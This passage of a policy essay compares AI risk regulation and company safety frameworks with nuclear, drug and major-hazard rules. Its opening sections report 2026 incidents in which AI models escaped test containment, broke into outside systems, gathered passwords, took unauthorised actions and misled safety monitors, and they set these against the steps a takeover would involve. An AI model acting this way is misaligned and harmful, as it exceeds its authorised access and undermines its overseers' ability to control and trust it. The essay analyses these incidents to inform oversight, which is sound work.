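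Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. The company added tests for this behaviour, increased monitoring and set stricter rules for outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

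Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and Google has confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

In another escape on 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a mechanism for stopping the model also failed. During the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to have to pause again.

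Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved shortly before Hinton's October interview, had become more persistent. Persistence makes a model more useful but can also lead it to take unauthorised actions.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a new control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The most capable research models also stop if the control system breaks down. These measures are a sensible response to a failed stop mechanism, and they extend the staged approach to the period before public release, when all these incidents happened.

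### How close did they come?

The table compares the July incident and Anthropic's four cases with the steps that a takeover would probably involve.

| Step | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the open internet | Yes, by breaking through barriers | Yes, through a testing partner's error |
| They break into outside systems | Yes | Yes |
| They work with other copies | Yes | No |
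| They pursue goals beyond their task | Partly | No |
| Operators become unable to stop them | No | No |
| People permanently lose control | No | No |

Anthropic also found no attempt to hide what had happened. In OpenAI's case, some copies stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other access that might be useful to the group. But the group had formed to pass a test, and the copies often interfered with one another. None of the incidents killed anyone, and the companies could still shut down the models involved.

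A precursor analysis would need the probability of each missing step. Anthropic came close to calculating one of these probabilities. One of its research models stopped an attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the incident, it usually carried on attacking, so the company concluded that it may have stopped by luck. Nuclear analysts treat the generator that happened to start in a similar way.

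Nobody has comparable data on the later steps. Suppose two analysts agree that three steps separated an incident from catastrophe. One gives each step a 1 in 100 chance and gets a conditional probability of catastrophe of 1 in a million, which barely qualifies the incident as a precursor by the nuclear commission's standard. The other gives each step a 1 in 5 chance and gets 1 in 125, which makes it a significant precursor.

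More incidents don't quickly settle the disagreement. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments. If each had carried a 1 in 125 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 80 would have been (124/125)⁸⁰, or about 53%, compared with 99.99% on the lower estimate. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

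### When the next model is different

Nuclear engineers can learn from last year's pump failures because next year's pumps will be much the same, but AI models change much faster. Six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July incident, its *Path to Astra* announced a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that the complexity added by each new level of ability makes safety arguments harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power.

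There is some evidence that near misses predict what kind of failure will come next. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same faults. In an earlier business test, for example, a Claude model found reasons to fix prices after describing the practice as unethical. The company did not consider the 2026 incidents a new type of failure, but they changed its view of how much harm the known types could do, which its earlier tests had not shown.

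Newer models also seem to have improved. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one.

A fall in recorded incidents could also mislead because models may conceal some violations. Suppose models commit 100 violations and conceal 10 of them, and developers then eliminate nine-tenths of the unconcealed ones. Recorded violations would fall by 90%, from 90 to 9, but the true number would fall only from 100 to 19, and 10 of those 19 would be concealed. Concealment may not have to be deliberate. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it because the model's written reasoning led them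 to treat the environment as simulated.

This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about whether lessons carry over, but not the stronger idea that a dangerous system would give no warning. The models of 2026 behaved recklessly in ways that people could detect, and the developers changed their methods as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to improve in this way, although nobody had given these models responsibility for anything important, and the models had obtained access that nobody meant them to have.

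The warnings may still come too slowly. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon, and a pause at one company does not slow the others. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a general slowdown, but Condon reports that President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, ruled out "putting on brakes".

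## What do AI laws and company policies use today?

California's SB 53 treats a risk from an AI model as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. HSE's limit on accidents at chemical sites also uses 50 deaths, perhaps by coincidence, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 gives no frequency and only requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

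The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition counts harm per incident, so it leaves out most harms to individual chatbot users. It would not cover 1,000 separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to, because no single incident would have more than 50 victims. It would cover a nerve agent attack that killed 51 people if a model had given the attackers expert help. HSE has separate limits for individual risk and for large accidents, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the individual limit.

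The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of each new model's risk assessment by the time they release the model. For models they use internally, they must send summaries of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

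A framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds. The state government cannot refuse permission for a release, so this is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in this group.

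Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

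Many near misses therefore fall outside the rule. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, nobody was hurt, and lawyers could argue about whether the models' unauthorised messages were deception. The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme covers much more, because it was set up to study incidents in which the reactor core survived.

### Who checks the companies?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

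Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the results, which government bodies can check. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the office that receives the incident reports.

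The critics are right about verification, since the law gives officials documents to read but no right to test a model. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A law that produces evidence could still be worth having, since drug regulators also learned what to ask for partly by reading what companies submitted.

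### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, neither of which is in force yet. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reports help if officials can act on them, such as by warning other developers about a new attack.

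Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This partly answers the criticism of California's law. But a company with a very lenient framework could pass if auditors only check whether it has followed that framework.

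There may also be too few people qualified to do the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed US federal framework, which would also depend on outside audits. It points out that certified assessors, agreed tests for severe risks, and measures of loss of control do not yet exist and will take years to create.

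The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as posing *systemic risk*. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice.

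The Code comes closest to HSE's approach because it requires companies to state *risk acceptance criteria*. A company must explain how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk meets its criteria. It must also define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin. Companies normally define the tiers by what a model can do. They may add probability estimates, but the Code doesn't require them or set a maximum acceptable probability.

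The Code also requires companies to report more than SB 53 does. If a model may have led to even one person's death, the company has ten days to report it, so the requirement also covers harms to individual users.

METR based its template mainly on the Code and warns companies that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could presumably adopt most of the template and satisfy a regulator without being safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Code and the Californian law, and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

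### Thresholds based on what a model can do

These laws mostly build on a method AI companies had already developed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A central element of these policies is the capability threshold, beyond which a model needs new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two levels. The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. eWeek reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 after acknowledging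 it was out of date.

Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, and released it in November. Whether that was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, and "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to show how much risk may remain.

Capability thresholds have a big advantage over HSE's limits, because a company can test a model's abilities before anybody has been hurt, without knowing how many terrorists there are or how a takeover might happen. But somebody still has to decide where to put the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to do this.

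### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly, as HSE's criteria do. Koessler and colleagues consider it the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to use it that way. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model.

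Here is an invented example. A company decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. Its analysts think that 20 people a year would seriously try to make a pathogen, and that anyone who succeeded would have a 1 in 100 chance of starting an epidemic. If the model raises each person's chance of making the pathogen by *q*, the extra yearly risk is about

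20 × *q* × 1/100 = 0.2*q*

This stays within the limit if *q* is at most 0.5 percentage points, so that value becomes the capability threshold. Suppose a later trial finds that the model raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. Without safeguards, the extra risk would then be 2% a year, which is 20 times the limit. Safeguards would therefore have to stop at least 95% of the people who would otherwise succeed because of the model.

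The answer is still only as accurate as the estimates. If 200 people would try each year, the threshold should be 0.05 percentage points. The test is also difficult. Even if novices never succeeded without help, the rule of three implies that 600 of them would have to try with the model, and all fail, to show that *q* was below 0.5 percentage points.

But the order of the decisions matters, because a company with a finished model and competitors about to release theirs could easily persuade itself that only two people a year would try to make a pathogen. It is harder to change a published threshold unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues recognise that any risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They don't want even capability thresholds to be based on a risk calculation alone, and think companies should also consider other things, including the benefits of AI.

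They cite US nuclear regulation as a precedent, since regulators there use risk thresholds to decide which safeguards are adequate. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the acceptable risk. This seems right, because most of the people who could die in an epidemic are not the company's customers and have no say in its decisions.

### How companies scored

Hardly any company has stated how much risk it would accept. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

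Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. Copying competitors would therefore not be enough to fix this weakness. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks.

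The criteria are demanding, and they measure what companies have written down. A company's engineers could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. But when a regulator enforces a company's own promises, as California does, vague promises leave it little to enforce.

There is some evidence of improvement since then, though not on this point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran broader tests and worked with outside testers. The institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last despite Europe's lead in regulation.

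The two sets of grades use different criteria, so they can't show whether companies have become clearer about acceptable risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still begins by identifying dangerous capability levels.

### A baseline that keeps rising

A company may also defend a model by arguing that its marginal risk is low, but that depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, three developers each release a model that helps novices make a weapon, and each will accept an increase in risk of up to 1.5 percentage points.

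| What the novice uses | Chance of success | Increase over the previous source | Increase over books and websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and websites | 1% | | |
| Model A | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Model B | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Model C | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |

All three pass if each developer compares its model with the previous one, but B and C fail if the comparison is with books and websites. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that they could all lower their standards together over time.

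A reasonable argument for the first comparison is that if anyone can already download Model A, refusing to release Model B prevents only one percentage point of the risk, along with whatever good Model B would have done. A company acting alone can't prevent more than that, but a government can, because it could have stopped Model A or required safeguards for all three.

SB 53 partly prevents the baseline from rising. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model only if similar information is publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model". Model C's developer therefore couldn't excuse its answers by pointing to Models A and B. But if somebody copied Model A's instructions onto a website, the information would then have a source other than a model. The law sets no baseline for threats that involve more than information, such as a model carrying out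 a cyberattack itself.

### Safety cases

A company can try to show that a model is safe enough in itself, rather than compare it with competing models. It would use a safety case, the structured argument that Marcus wanted companies to submit for a licence. In Britain, companies have needed safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since an inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died.

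For frontier AI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists three typical arguments: that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, and that the model is unlikely to try.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable and the danger grows. A developer can't argue that a model rated "Critical" for cyberattacks is unable to carry out a serious one. The developer then has to rely on its safeguards, which may share a weakness, or on the model's good behaviour, which may be different outside a test.

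Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a company framework that included a review of a safety case before deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, along with new reviews before internal use and public release.

A written safety case lets critics challenge a particular part of it, as Fouchier's published estimate for his bird flu laboratory did. But it is much more useful if someone outside the company can read and reject it. A regulator must accept a British oil platform's safety case before the operator can run the platform, while OpenAI reviews its own safety cases.

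### Hazard levels modelled on nuclear facilities

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have federal agencies rather than companies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would include the national laboratories and the health and intelligence agencies. Within six months, they would publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

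The proposal follows the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and the US Department of Energy's three categories for nuclear facilities. The nuclear categories depend on whether an accident could have serious consequences beyond the site, across the site or only close by. Analysts choose the category mainly from the amount and type of radioactive material, before accounting for safeguards, and don't need to know how likely an accident is.

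A threshold based on a measurable quantity, such as a kilogram of plutonium, is attractive for AI because the probabilities are so uncertain, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Regulators can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to select models for closer examination. Capability tests are a better guide, but a model that does badly on a test may do much better once somebody connects it to other software or asks it a better question.

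Six months also looks too short if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that the underlying tests will take years to develop. A rough scale might still be better than none, as long as the agencies can revise it quickly.

The second part of the proposal seems stronger. Independent federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, as examiners already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would review safeguards while developers were still building a model. SB 53 has no such system. An examiner might have noticed OpenAI's models exchanging forbidden messages well before the company understood what the messages meant. The proposal leaves open whether examiners could block a release.

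For military and intelligence uses, contractors would have to disclose known risks and complete risk assessments and independent tests before deployment. Companies that knowingly hid serious dangers could be liable for the harm.

### What these rules take from drugs and major hazards

| System | Harm it counts | Numerical limit on probability | What prompts action | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
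| US drug approval | Per patient | None | An application to sell, then reports of adverse events | Both |
| HSE's criteria | Per person and per accident | Yes | An estimate of the risk | Before |
| SB 53 | Per incident | None | A new model or a critical safety incident | Disclosure before, incident reports mostly after |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm, plus serious incidents with as few as one death | None, though each company must state its criteria | A model reaching a risk tier, or a serious incident | Both |
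| Company frameworks | Large-scale harm, judged from a model's abilities | Usually none | A test result above a threshold | Before |

New York and Illinois follow California's approach, with faster reports in one and audits in the other.

The incident reports resemble reports of drug side effects, but there would be far fewer of them. A drug regulator can look for patterns among thousands of reports, while California may receive a handful, each about a different model. Those reports will be more useful if investigators study each one in detail, as they do with plane crashes, than if they wait for a statistical pattern. The reviews before release also resemble drug approval, except that the company, rather than a regulator like the FDA, decides whether to release its model.

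Most of the rest is closer to major-hazard regulation. SB 53 counts victims per incident, the EU Code calls for acceptance criteria, and safety cases and hazard levels come from dangerous industries. But the American state laws include neither a power to refuse approval, which gives drug regulation its force, nor a published limit on risk like HSE's, which does the same for major-hazard regulation.

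British politicians have noticed similar omissions in Britain. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's AI regulation. The first was the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks. Others concerned safety evidence before release, controls on models that companies use internally, and the power to stop a dangerous system.

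The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", for which the two older systems are not much help. The FDA can withdraw a drug and HSE can shut down a plant, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. A developer who releases weights openly therefore needs to assess the risk correctly beforehand, including the risk from changes other people make to the model later.

Neither system limits the combined risk from all companies and countries. HSE has little need to, because a gas cloud in France won't reach Birmingham, but an epidemic that started anywhere could reach California.
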